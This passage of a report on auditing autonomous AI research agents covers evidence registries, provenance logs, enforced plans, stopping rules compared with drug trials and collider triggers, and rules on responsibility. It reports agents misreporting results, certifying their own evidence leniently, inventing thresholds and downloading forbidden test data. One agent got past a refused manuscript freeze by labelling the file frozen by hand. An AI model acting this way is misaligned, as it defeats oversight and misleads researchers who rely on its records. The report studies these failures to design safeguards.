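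Weaker models used the protocol less fully. On one task, GPT-5.5 averaged 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses, ran calculations and abandoned all three without attaching any of the results, so the registry for that run contains no evidence.

### Who judges the evidence

The agent that proposes a hypothesis also certifies the evidence and sets the belief in it. The evidence gate checks that the agent has certified a result, but not whether it should have. If a simulation stops too early and the agent wrongly certifies it as complete, the belief can still change. This is a serious weakness because Lee and colleagues often found agents checking their own work leniently.

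An agent can also protect a favourite hypothesis by declining to certify a result that contradicts it. The result stays in the log but has no effect on the belief. An auditor could look for this by comparing how often the agent certifies supporting and contrary evidence. A large gap would show the auditor which results to rerun first, but it would not prove bias, since the contrary results might be worse.

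The developers acknowledge that the agent assesses its own evidence. They suggest replacing its judgement with programmed checks where possible, or adding a separate agent to review the evidence and the changes in belief. A program could confirm that a simulation had settled, for example, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the simulation addressed the right question.

Requiring a number may also encourage an agent to make one up. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the IdeaHorizon team's description of its own research platform, AFS, gives an example from a historical topic with nothing to measure. A rule required a numerical threshold for rejecting the hypothesis, so the model invented a gap of 20 years. HEP's beliefs could be just as arbitrary, even with a written reason beside each one.

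### Tying each claim to its evidence

HEP organises its record around hypotheses, but a reviewer often starts with a sentence in a finished paper. The reviewer can trace that sentence with a provenance record, which stores the data, code and steps that led to a claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes giving each claim its own entry, linked to the exact value it relies on and to the checker's verdict. In one of its examples, a draft reports a score of 87.4 while the results table contains 84.7. A checking program records the mismatch, and a reviewer can find it without reading thousands of log entries.

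The proposal would also let a company hide the contents of a confidential entry, but the entry itself would have to stay in the log so reviewers could tell private evidence from missing evidence. This rule might have helped readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. So far the proposal rests on worked examples, and it suggests comparing reviewers who have such records with reviewers who don't.

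A record is more trustworthy if the agent doesn't choose what goes into it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that copies an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs as it works. This would have captured the calculations that GPT-4.1 never attached to its hypotheses. A second agent then groups the records and links them to claims. The paper cautions that these links are an interpretation, but the copied records don't depend on them. The researchers demonstrated the software on two sessions, one analysing air-quality data and one writing code.

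Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured whether such records help. Their system saves a checkpoint of every action, and a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis between rounds of research. They took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. They scored it with a measure called F1:

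F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the auditor's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of the altered claims that it finds. The auditor scored 0.965 with the project's records and 0.268 with only the report. The score with records is impressive, but the lower score somewhat exaggerates the difference, because flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. The auditor without records must therefore have missed most of the altered claims, perhaps because it tended not to flag claims without evidence.

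The way a system organises its records also affects whether auditors notice errors. Only three of six auditors examining the files of Kosmos, another research agent, noticed that a report had raised a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. The correct number was in the files, but the relevant summary pointed to the file containing it without stating the number.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an AI assistant that could search them. The group with the assistant reported 33 errors, 14 of which matched planted ones. The other group reported 21, of which one matched. The groups were very small, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the checkpoints from that of the assistant. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

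The records exposed at least one fault that nobody had planted. An agent had downloaded test data after being told not to. The team found the round in which this happened, restored the checkpoint from before it, and reran the research with tighter controls. Checkpoints therefore let people undo a decision as well as audit it. People could use the same method to reopen an inquiry that an agent had stopped too early.

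### What a record cannot prove

These tests measure whether a report matches its records, which, as Queen and colleagues point out, is different from whether the science is correct. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes agents whose code runs and produces plausible numbers while silently breaking the experiment's fixed conditions. A record could link the resulting claim to the right code and output even though the claim is unsupported.

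Questions about what an agent did are usually easier to settle. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit of three tasks that separates unverifiable records from supported ones. Records can also be wrong, and *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a stored sequence of steps may not be the sequence that ran.

A record also can't show that an agent considered every reasonable idea. HEP stores the hypotheses that an agent registers, so an idea dismissed before registration may leave no trace in the record. A stated belief doesn't prove that the belief drove the decision, either. An agent might decide to drop a hypothesis because the next test is expensive, then lower its belief to 0.16 so that the software accepts a refutation. An auditor could check for this by reversing the evidence and running the agent again.

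### Rules that the software enforces

AFS goes further than HEP in taking decisions away from the agent. An experiment can't start until the agent has frozen a plan that states what would count as an answer. The software then counts how many of the plan's conditions the evidence has met and ignores the agent's own count. The part of the system that runs an experiment cannot decide whether the hypothesis is true. A separate part does that, whereas in HEP one agent does both. The separation is sensible, but the parts may still make the same mistakes, since every AFS result whose model was recorded came from the DeepSeek V4 family.

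The team added some of these rules after agents got around weaker ones. In one project, the software refused to freeze a manuscript because a review had asked for revisions. The agent saved the manuscript again with a label marking it frozen, and noted in the record that the proper tool had "mechanically rejected" its request. The software now refuses any attempt to add that label by hand.

Strict rules can also reject good work. In another project, an agent supplied evidence for 12 conditions but added a question number to each condition's name. The names no longer matched the frozen plan, so the software counted none of the conditions as met and later blocked the agent from writing the paper, though the evidence may have been good. AFS now gives agents the exact names in advance and lists them again if the agent's names don't match.

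An earlier version of AFS ended any run that failed certain quality checks, one of which required at least five citations for claims. Across 324 transcripts, the team found 87 sequences of failed checks, and in 76 of them the work never passed. The paper-writing part of the system completed none of its 17 runs. The team stopped the checks from ending runs and now sends their results to a reviewer. A citation count is a poor reason to end an inquiry, though nobody knows how many of the stopped runs would have produced anything useful.

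AFS now stops a run for lack of progress only after six identical responses in a row with no lasting change to the project's files. If the agent keeps writing different text but changes nothing, the system records a notice every 15 turns and lets it continue. This protects slow work, such as waiting for a long simulation, but one run in another project used 17.5 million tokens without hitting a limit.

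The best evidence for frozen plans comes from a study of the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Physicists know its critical temperature exactly: 2.269185 in the model's units. The agent predicted that its simulations would agree to within two standard errors and specified a weighted fit, which gives more influence to the more precise data points. Its first draft claimed success. The draft described the weighted fit but reported the number from an unweighted one, which was 1.2 standard errors from the exact value. The weighted fit gave 2.268776 with a standard error of 0.000148:

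(2.269185 − 2.268776) / 0.000148 ≈ 2.8 standard errors

Under the agent's own frozen plan, the result refuted its hypothesis, but the paper used the number from a more convenient fit. Four rounds of automated review missed the switch, and a person caught it. Because the plan specified which fit counted, the agent could not defend the other one.

These safeguards take time. In a smaller, 131-minute version of the Ising study, review, coordination and finalising the evidence took close to half the time. The IdeaHorizon team reports no benchmark and has not tested the same model with individual rules switched off, so its examples can't show how much the rules improve research. *Research-Native by Construction* also concedes that the rules don't block an unsound method, such as choosing a model and validating it on the same sample.

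### A display for reviewing many papers

Even well-organised records are of little use if nobody has time to read them. An automated system called FARS produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, roughly one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a display that helps people decide which of these papers to read. It shows how topics change over time, which criticisms recur and which fields get the best reviews. The most common complaints about weak papers included poor comparisons with existing methods and too little statistical testing.

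They tried the display on 103 FARS papers, using scores and comments from an AI reviewer. One chart plots each paper's novelty against its "impact", with the suggestion that people look first at papers that rank high on both. Both measures are crude. Novelty depends on how rare a paper's keywords are in the collection, so an unusual term can make an ordinary paper look original. "Impact" is the AI reviewer's score, and about three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6.

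Pal and Mueller acknowledge that the display does not validate scientific claims and that errors in the papers and the reviews may compound. Experts in the papers' subjects have not yet evaluated the display. Using it may still be better than reading papers in a random order, but a sound paper with common keywords and an unfair review would be near the bottom of the list. People could check for this by also reading a few randomly chosen low-ranked papers.

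The display covers only finished papers, so a project that FARS abandoned would not appear. Pal and Mueller suggest adding experiment logs and planning records in a future version, which could make some abandoned work visible.

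## Checking what was stopped or thrown away: the aducanumab trials and particle-collider triggers

Records let a person find an abandoned experiment, but someone must still judge whether abandoning it was right. Doctors and physicists have made similar checks for years. A clinical trial can stop early because its drug seems not to work, and detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, discard most of their data within microseconds. When the drug company Biogen halted two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019, the stopping rule and the data survived, so people could work out what had gone wrong. Physicists can't recover a collision they have discarded, so they estimate their losses from a random sample.

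### Who decides to stop a trial

The two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design and tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears clumps of the protein amyloid from the brain. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 3,285 patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks for up to 76 weeks. The main outcome was the change over 78 weeks in a score for thinking and daily functioning, which runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse impairment.

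Neither the patients nor the staff who rated them knew who was getting aducanumab, and seeing early results could have biased the ratings. Biogen therefore had an outside contractor, IQVIA, analyse the interim data with the treatment groups revealed. An independent data monitoring committee of neurologists and statisticians reviewed the analysis and advised Biogen whether to continue.

The committee used a futility rule, which ends a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit so that patients don't keep taking an ineffective drug. The trial plans set out the rule before the interim analysis. The trials would count as futile if the conditional power, the chance of eventual success given the data so far, was below 20% for both doses in both trials.

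An agent often does all of these jobs itself, as the one that studied personas did when it stopped exploring after five hours.

### Conditional power

The standard formula is

conditional power = Φ( (Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Z is the benefit seen so far divided by its standard error, and t is the share of the planned data already collected. θ is the assumed effect of the drug, expressed as the average Z a complete trial would reach if the drug had that effect throughout. The first term is what the existing data contribute to the final Z, and the second is what the remaining data should add. A final Z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Dividing by √(1 − t) allows for chance variation in the remaining data, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability.

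The answer depends heavily on θ. A common choice is to assume the trial's current trend will continue, which gives θ = Z/√t. Under its rule, Biogen instead estimated the future effect from both trials combined.

Suppose two identical trials are halfway through, with Z at 1.5 in trial A and −1 in trial B (invented figures). On its own trend, trial A has a θ of 1.5/√0.5, or 2.12, and a conditional power of Φ((1.06 + 1.06 − 1.96)/0.71), or about 59%. Pooling the trials lowers θ to 0.35, the average of 2.12 and −1.41, and lowers trial A's conditional power to Φ((1.06 + 0.18 − 1.96)/0.71), or about 15%.

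| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Z at the halfway point | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Conditional power on the trial's own trend | 59% | 0% |
| Conditional power on the pooled trend | 15% | 0% |

With a 20% threshold, the pooled rule stops both trials, although trial A had a more than 50% chance of success if its own trend continued.

When a stopping rule is fixed in advance, statisticians can also calculate how often it would stop a trial of a drug that works. Biogen designed each trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit it hoped for. Suppose a single such trial stopped whenever its conditional power, assuming its own trend continued, was below 20% at the halfway point. It would stop about 9% of the time even if the drug worked as well as hoped. The biostatistician Scott Emerson explains in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022) that he would have used a threshold of 1.5% at that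 point, which would cut the figure to about 2%. Biogen's rule was more cautious than a single-trial rule in one way, because both trials had to fall below the threshold.

If an agent stops when it judges that it has done enough, someone would have to measure the equivalent error rate by experiment, because no formula gives it.

### What the later data showed

The interim data ran to 26 December 2018, when about half of the patients had been enrolled long enough to complete 78 weeks. The results met the futility criteria, the committee recommended stopping, and Biogen halted both trials on 21 March 2019.

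The two trials' results had been diverging, much like those in the example. When Biogen recalculated the conditional power of the high dose from each trial's own data, it got 59% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. By that calculation, the rule would not have stopped either trial.

Patients had also continued their treatment and tests between December and March, with their group assignments still hidden. Those results gave the final analysis 65.2% more observations than the interim one. The table compares the high dose with the placebo. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect.

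| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline in the interim data | 18% less than placebo | 15% more than placebo |
| Decline in the final data | 22% less than placebo | 2% more than placebo |
| Final p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

In June 2019, less than three months after the halt, Biogen and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that it would have been better not to declare the trials futile.

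### Why the halt was disputed

Pooling was defensible beforehand. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of them Biogen employees, explain that pooling tends to work better than separate calculations when the effects in two trials differ only a little, and these trials had identical designs. But the rule also assumed that the effect would stay much the same over time. The researchers concede that someone should have checked both assumptions before the trials stopped.

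A change of dose had already undermined the second assumption. In March 2017, Biogen raised the target dose in the high-dose group from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, who made up about two thirds of the participants. Most of the interim data came from patients who had enrolled early and had spent less time on the higher dose. The analysis was therefore partly using results from a weaker treatment to predict the effect of a stronger one. Emerson argues that Biogen should have abandoned the futility analysis after this change.

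The committee and Biogen also had some freedom to depart from the rule, which Emerson points out was not binding. He adds that a careful look at the two trials would have suggested a difference between them, and that 15–20% more statistical information was available by March. He would have examined that data before acting on the recommendation. Independent reviewers with full access to the results still followed a faulty rule, so an outside committee would not automatically protect an agent's research either.

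A faulty halt doesn't prove that the drug works. One trial succeeded and the other failed, and choosing the better of two trials roughly doubles the chance of a false positive. If the drug did nothing, the chance that at least one trial would produce a p-value of 0.012 or lower is about 2.4% (1 − 0.988²). Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* reports that none of the 11 members of an FDA advisory panel considered the evidence sufficient for approval.

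The re-examination was controversial. A joint FDA and Biogen "collaborative workstream" first met in July 2019, according to documents released by House Oversight Democrats. In its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020), the campaign group Public Citizen objected to how closely the agency had worked with the company and said that an objective reading of the trials did not support the FDA's enthusiasm. In June 2021, the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. Emerson considers amyloid an unproven stand-in for clinical benefit, and the FDA's statisticians had opposed approval.

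The halt may therefore have been a false rejection, or it may have been the right decision based on a bad calculation. More data would have helped settle the question, but the halt ended the treatment that would have produced them. Emerson estimates that the trials finished with only about 75% of the statistical information they were meant to collect. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* adds that the same futility analysis ended a smaller trial, EVOLVE, in July 2019. An entry in a shared registry of dead ends could likewise stop work elsewhere.

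### Why anyone could re-examine it

Critics could identify the pooling assumption because the rule was written down. The data from each trial were also still available separately, so a statistician could test the assumption by changing θ and repeating the calculation.

The later data were usable because nobody running the trials had known a halt was coming. *A Phase 3 Multicenter, Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled, Parallel-Group Study*, Biogen's report on ENGAGE, states that the new analysis excluded efficacy results from after 20 March, the day before the halt was announced. In that analysis, the high-dose group no longer looked markedly worse than placebo, as it had in the interim data.

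Biogen also had a strong financial interest in the drug, which made a re-examination of the trials likely but gave critics a reason to distrust the result. When an agent drops a hypothesis, usually no company has money at stake, so a laboratory would need a routine way of choosing which decisions to revisit.

### What a trigger throws away

Particle physicists have such a routine. CMS, one of the large detectors at the LHC, observes about 40 million collision events a second. *Anomaly Detection With Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2020) puts each event at about a megabyte, so storing everything would mean recording about 40 terabytes a second. A trigger therefore selects which events to keep.

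The first stage, the Level-1 trigger, runs on custom electronics and keeps about 100,000 events a second, or one in 400. It has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each event, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). In the 2020 description, software on a computer farm then cut the number to about 1,000 a second, or one in 40,000 of the original events.

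Conventional triggers select events with features that physicists chose in advance, such as particles with high momentum. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) warns that a rejected event cannot be recovered, so a trigger built only around expected signals limits every later analysis.

To measure the losses, physicists also need events that no such rule has selected. CMS records some at random, whatever they contain, and calls them zero-bias data. The sample includes events that the normal trigger would have rejected, so physicists can apply the trigger's rules to it and count how many events of a given kind would survive:

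efficiency = events of that kind that the trigger would keep / all events of that kind in the sample

In an invented example, the sample contains 2,000 events with a pair of low-energy muons (heavier relatives of the electron), and the trigger would have kept 1,500 of them. Its efficiency is then 75%, so physicists can infer that it loses about a quarter of such events, even though the lost ones no longer exist. The method needs only a random sample and a way to recognise the events of interest.

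It works poorly for very rare events, because even a large random sample may not contain any. For those, physicists rely on simulations.

### How CMS checks its anomaly trigger

CMS has added two machine-learning programs to its Level-1 trigger to catch events that the conventional rules miss. AXOL1TL examines reconstructed objects such as muons and jets (sprays of particles), while CICADA examines the pattern of energy deposited in part of the detector. Both are based on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and then rebuild it. A network trained on ordinary events tends to rebuild unusual ones badly.

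*Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) gives the score that AXOL1TL has used since its 2025 update:

anomaly score = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Here xᵢ is an input value and xᵢ′ is the network's reconstruction of it. The trigger keeps an event if its score exceeds a threshold. *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023) explains that physicists set such thresholds according to how many events they can record. An event just below the threshold may be nearly as unusual as one just above it.

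The physicists first ran AXOL1TL on a copy of the trigger board to see how it scored real events before it affected which ones the experiment kept. A laboratory could try out a new hypothesis filter the same way, by recording its decisions for a while and testing the hypotheses regardless.

They also tested the programs on data the networks had not learned from. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that half of the 2023 zero-bias data went into training and the other half into validation and testing. They used random events to estimate how often a program would fire and simulated events to estimate which signals it would catch. For a hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson into four particles called b quarks, AXOL1TL was projected to give a 46% gain in efficiency over the rest of the Level-1 trigger while selecting 1,000 events a second.

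In 2024, the two programs selected more than four billion events for permanent storage. Events that no other trigger had chosen took up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate. To check the recorded data, physicists plotted the combined mass of muon pairs in AXOL1TL's events. Known particles that decay into two muons should appear in this plot as peaks at the right masses.

These checks can't measure how well the programs catch something entirely new. An anomaly trigger is meant to find things nobody has proposed, but the simulated signals used to test it come from existing theories.

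These programs add events to those the conventional triggers keep, though, which limits the damage from mistakes. If AXOL1TL gives an interesting event a low score, another trigger may still save it. A laboratory could use a second filter in the same way, reserving perhaps 1% of its tests for hypotheses that its main agent rejected but that look promising by some other measure.

### How many discarded items to check

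Suppose an auditor picks n discarded items at random, re-examines them and finds that none was wrongly dropped. If the true share of wrong rejections is p, the probability of such a clean sample is about (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any value of p that would make this probability less than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

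p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a random sample of 300 rejected items contains no errors, the error rate is below about 1%, whether the agent rejected a thousand items or a million. If it rejected a million, up to about 10,000 of those rejections could still be wrong. At a collider, if three million random events contained none of a certain kind, such events could still make up one in a million, which at CMS would be 40 a second.

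In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 10 of the 865 that the agent dropped were true, but the laboratory could not have known whether the number was 10 or 100. For both numbers, the table gives the chance that re-examining a random sample of the dropped hypotheses would find no true ones, assuming that re-examination always gives the right answer.

| Dropped hypotheses re-examined | Chance of missing all, if 10 are true | Chance of missing all, if 100 are true | Limit on the error rate if none is found |
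|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 29% | less than 0.01% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.4% | less than 0.01% | 1% |

A sample of 300 would contain on average about 3.5 true hypotheses with the better agent and about 35 with the worse one, so the laboratory could easily tell them apart. But testing that many would more than triple the laboratory's work, since the agent had recommended only 135 hypotheses for testing. Thirty extra tests would expose the worse agent about 98% of the time, but would probably find none of the 10 true hypotheses that the better agent had dropped.

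Real tests are imperfect, and false positives are the bigger problem here. If a test wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses, testing a sample of 300 would produce about 15 false discoveries alongside the three or four real ones. The laboratory would have to retest every apparent success. A second, independent test would reduce the 15 false discoveries to fewer than one on average.

The auditor should also draw the sample after the agent has made its decisions, so the agent can't take more care over the rejections that someone will check.

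### Where the comparison fails

Every event that CMS rejects has occurred in the detector, so physicists can sample at random from all events. But an agent's options are open-ended, and auditors can sample only from the ideas it recorded. An agent could also lower its apparent error rate by recording many obviously bad ideas and rejecting them.

Re-examination can also cost far more than it does at a collider, where a computer can apply the trigger's rules to a stored event. Repeating 300 projects like those Kirgis and his colleagues set, at six days and up to $3,000 in model use each, could take 1,800 days of agent time and cost up to $900,000. A laboratory with projects that large might reopen only three. If all three were dead ends, the rule of three would put no useful limit on the error rate.

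An agent's rejected hypotheses are easier to keep than a collider's data. CMS has to discard most of its data because it can't store 40 terabytes a second, but the text of 865 rejected hypotheses would fit in a small file. If the laboratory keeps that file, it can test a dropped idea years later, perhaps when the test has become cheaper.

Stopped inquiries are harder to sample than dropped hypotheses because it is often unclear what finishing them would have meant. The aducanumab trials had a planned length and number of patients and one main outcome, so people could ask what would have happened if the trials had run to the end. An auditor who restarts an agent's abandoned project has to decide how long to continue, and finding nothing after another day doesn't prove that another week would have been fruitless. A plan written before the project starts, with a minimum amount of work and a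 result that would justify stopping, would at least give the auditor something definite to check.

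## Who answers for an agent's decision: authorship, misconduct and liability rules

An audit may show that an agent wrongly discarded something, but it doesn't settle who has to correct the record or face a penalty. In a hypothetical case, a scientist at a US university with a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks an agent to analyse 60 measurements of how far a compound lowers the level of a protein in mice. The agent drops 12 of them as faulty and drafts a paper that reports a significant effect without mentioning the exclusions. She publishes it without looking at the data. Other laboratories fail to reproduce the effect, and one asks for her records and finds the 12 measurements.

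The finding depended on leaving out 12 of the 60 readings. In the other 48, the average drop is 1.0 unit and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is 3/√48, or 0.43. The effect is therefore 2.3 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of 1.96. With all 60 readings, the average drop falls to 0.6 and the standard error to 0.39, so the effect is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The scientist could have found this in minutes by running the analysis both ways. A broken instrument might still have produced all 12 readings, but she needed a good reason to exclude them.

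Four sets of rules might apply, and they place most of the burden on her.

| Rules | Scientist | University or company | Developer of the agent | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship policies | Take responsibility for the paper, disclose the agent's role, correct errors | None | None | Publish the correction or retraction |
| US research misconduct rule | Answer the allegation | Respond to the allegation and report it | None | None |
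| EU AI Act, if she worked in Europe | None that covers the dropped data | None that covers the dropped data | None, if it built the agent solely for research | None |
| FDA guidance, if the data supported a drug application | None directly | The applicant should show that the agent suits the task | None directly | None |

### What authors have to do

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, report that most publishers and journals don't allow AI systems to be authors. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, adopted a similar policy in 2023 and holds human authors fully responsible for their papers' contents. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an exception, the Agents4Science conference, which invites papers in which AI systems are the main contributors.

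Resnik and colleagues defend the ban on the grounds that authors must be able to take moral responsibility. They compare an agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage but is too young to blame, while a parent who failed to supervise can be at fault. They give the scientist three duties: to oversee the agent, to disclose what it did, and to answer for the research after publication. In the example, she neglected the first two but can still fulfil the third by sharing the data, answering questions and correcting or retracting the paper.

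A disclosure can be accurate and still omit what readers need to know. Even if the paper had stated that an agent analysed the data, and which model it used, readers would not have learned about the 12 excluded measurements. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that standard descriptions of contributors' roles may not show who authorised an important research decision. Readers would have learned more from one sentence giving the number of excluded measurements and the reason for excluding them.

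The paper may also have no eligible author. The agent can't qualify, and the scientist may not have contributed enough if she only read and approved the draft. Resnik and colleagues want people to be substantially involved from the start. As a second-best remedy, they suggest that a person could add work later, such as auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. An audit would probably have caught the problem here.

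Some scholars would allow AI systems to be listed as authors while keeping people answerable for the research. That would change who gets credit, but the same scientist would still have to correct the paper.

### When omitted data count as misconduct

The US research misconduct rule, 42 CFR Part 93, covers research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. The government revised it in 2024, and institutions had to follow the new version from 1 January 2026, according to the law-firm article *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*. The current text, copied in CustomsMobile's *§ 93.212*, defines falsification to include omitting data "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record". The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) used the same words.

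Leaving out faulty readings is therefore not falsification in itself. If the paper had reported the exclusions and the reason for them, readers could have judged them. The agent's log probably doesn't make up for the lack of disclosure in the paper, because the current federal rule (eCFR) treats journal articles as part of the research record.

A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice and proof that the person more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. CustomsMobile's *§ 93.234* excludes honest error and differences of opinion from misconduct. The outcome therefore depends on what the scientist knew. The table applies the rule's wording to four versions of the case, none taken from a decided case.

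| What the scientist did | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Reported the 12 exclusions with a reason that later proved wrong | Honest error |
| Never looked, and had no particular reason to suspect the agent | Negligence, which is not enough for a finding |
| Never looked, although the agent had hidden exclusions in an earlier draft | Recklessness |
| Saw that the result depended on the exclusions and left them out of the paper | Knowing or intentional falsification |

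Resnik and colleagues take a stricter view of the second version, arguing that conducting research with AI without reviewing its output is reckless. They also acknowledge that charging a scientist with misconduct for what an agent did would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins. Evidence that agents often reject sound data gives their view some support. But a careless scientist would have a reasonable defence, because knowing that an agent makes mistakes is different from knowing that it may misrepresent the data.

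The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases, released its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) in May, including a section on reckless misconduct. In August, it published guidance on generative AI that, according to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, creates no new category of AI misconduct and leaves the legal standard unchanged. The National Science Foundation, which funds other fields, is more explicit. Its policy, quoted in Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, states that people can commit misconduct through AI tools.

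Under the federal rule, scientists have mixed incentives to keep an agent's logs. The institution has to prove misconduct, and it can use missing records as evidence if the scientist knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Neither condition applies to a scientist whose agent never kept a log. But she has to prove any defence she raises, and a log showing why the agent excluded the readings could help her prove honest error.

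Misconduct findings are also rare. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* notes, however, that published findings are not the only result of ORI's work. And the rule applies only if someone misrepresents research. If the agent had wrongly abandoned the compound after a weak test but kept an accurate record, nobody would have falsified anything. For the same reason, most of the redundancy and termination decisions in the earlier cases would fall outside the rule.

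### What the developer and the drug company owe

The misconduct rule deals with institutions and researchers who receive or apply for federal support, so it would not cover the agent's developer, even if the developer knew that the agent tended to discard low readings.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates developers but exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a dedicated research agent would be exempt. A general-purpose agent that companies also use for office work probably would not be, but its developer's duties, which include a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, have little to do with dropped measurements. Mo also concludes that the Act doesn't address the checking of AI-assisted science. She cites a 2021 article on the draft Act, but the exemption in the final law supports her conclusion.

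The FDA comes closer to asking whether an agent can be trusted with a particular decision. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI that helps produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company applying for approval should first define the question and the AI's exact role, then assess the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the AI and how serious a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the more evidence the company should provide that the AI is credible in that role.

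The mouse study would probably fall outside this FDA guidance, which excludes drug discovery. But if the 60 measurements came from patients in a trial, the risk would be high, because the agent alone chose the exclusions and they determined whether the drug appeared to work. The company could test the agent beforehand on matched sets of sound and damaged data. This seems better than waiting for a finding to fail and then asking what the scientist knew. However, the guidance is a recommendation, and few laboratories could afford such tests for every analysis.

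If the failed finding harmed someone, a court might have to decide who pays. Resnik and colleagues say that the scientist's liability would depend on the law and the facts. They expect companies that sell or use agents to try to avoid liability, and suggest that this could create pressure to give AI systems legal status, as corporations have. An agent has no money for compensation, so holding it liable could leave the injured person with nothing.

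### Dividing responsibility among the people involved

Resnik and colleagues expect some researchers to find their position punitive. People don't usually hold senior scientists fully responsible for misconduct by their students, and Resnik and colleagues themselves advise scientists to treat an agent like a graduate student. They reply that excusing the scientist would leave nobody responsible. But the scientist could share responsibility with others.

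In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King argues that it is too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything an agent does. Model developers, toolmakers, laboratory operators, institutions, funders and publishers all have some influence. He would divide responsibility according to who controlled the action, who knew of the risk or could have foreseen it, who could have prevented the harm, and who had a formal duty to do so.

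In the example, the scientist could have prevented the harm most easily, by comparing the two analyses. If the developer knew that the agent discarded low readings and didn't warn users, it should bear part of the blame. The university should too, if it approved the agent without requiring a record of exclusions.

King proposes that institutions draw up a responsibility map before they deploy an autonomous system. It would name the people who authorise each class of experiment, monitor the system, suspend it, verify its conclusions, investigate failures, report incidents, and are legally and ethically accountable. For the mouse study, a useful map would also name the person who approves data exclusions, because someone assigned to verify the conclusions could check every calculation on the 48 measurements without asking about the other 12.

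A university would need a contract to require an outside developer to report known faults, because naming the company on a map of responsibilities doesn't bind it. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect tasks to pass between people and agents at different institutions, and propose infrastructure for tracking accountability and liability. Without it, each participant could plausibly blame another.

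*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts instead that whoever created the system will at first have both the responsibility and the credit for its results. Developers can fix a fault for every user at once, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for it. But they may never see a particular laboratory's data, and only the laboratory can tell whether its instrument was broken.

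### Running an experiment and accepting its result

DeBardeleben would let the agent run low-risk experiments on its own, but a separate review would decide which results the research program accepts as evidence. He would let this division of authority change as people learn how reliable the system is.

Under this arrangement, the agent could mark the 12 measurements as suspect but not remove them from the evidence. The reviewer would receive all 60, the agent's reasons and both versions of the analysis. She would need to examine one proposed exclusion instead of every step the agent took.

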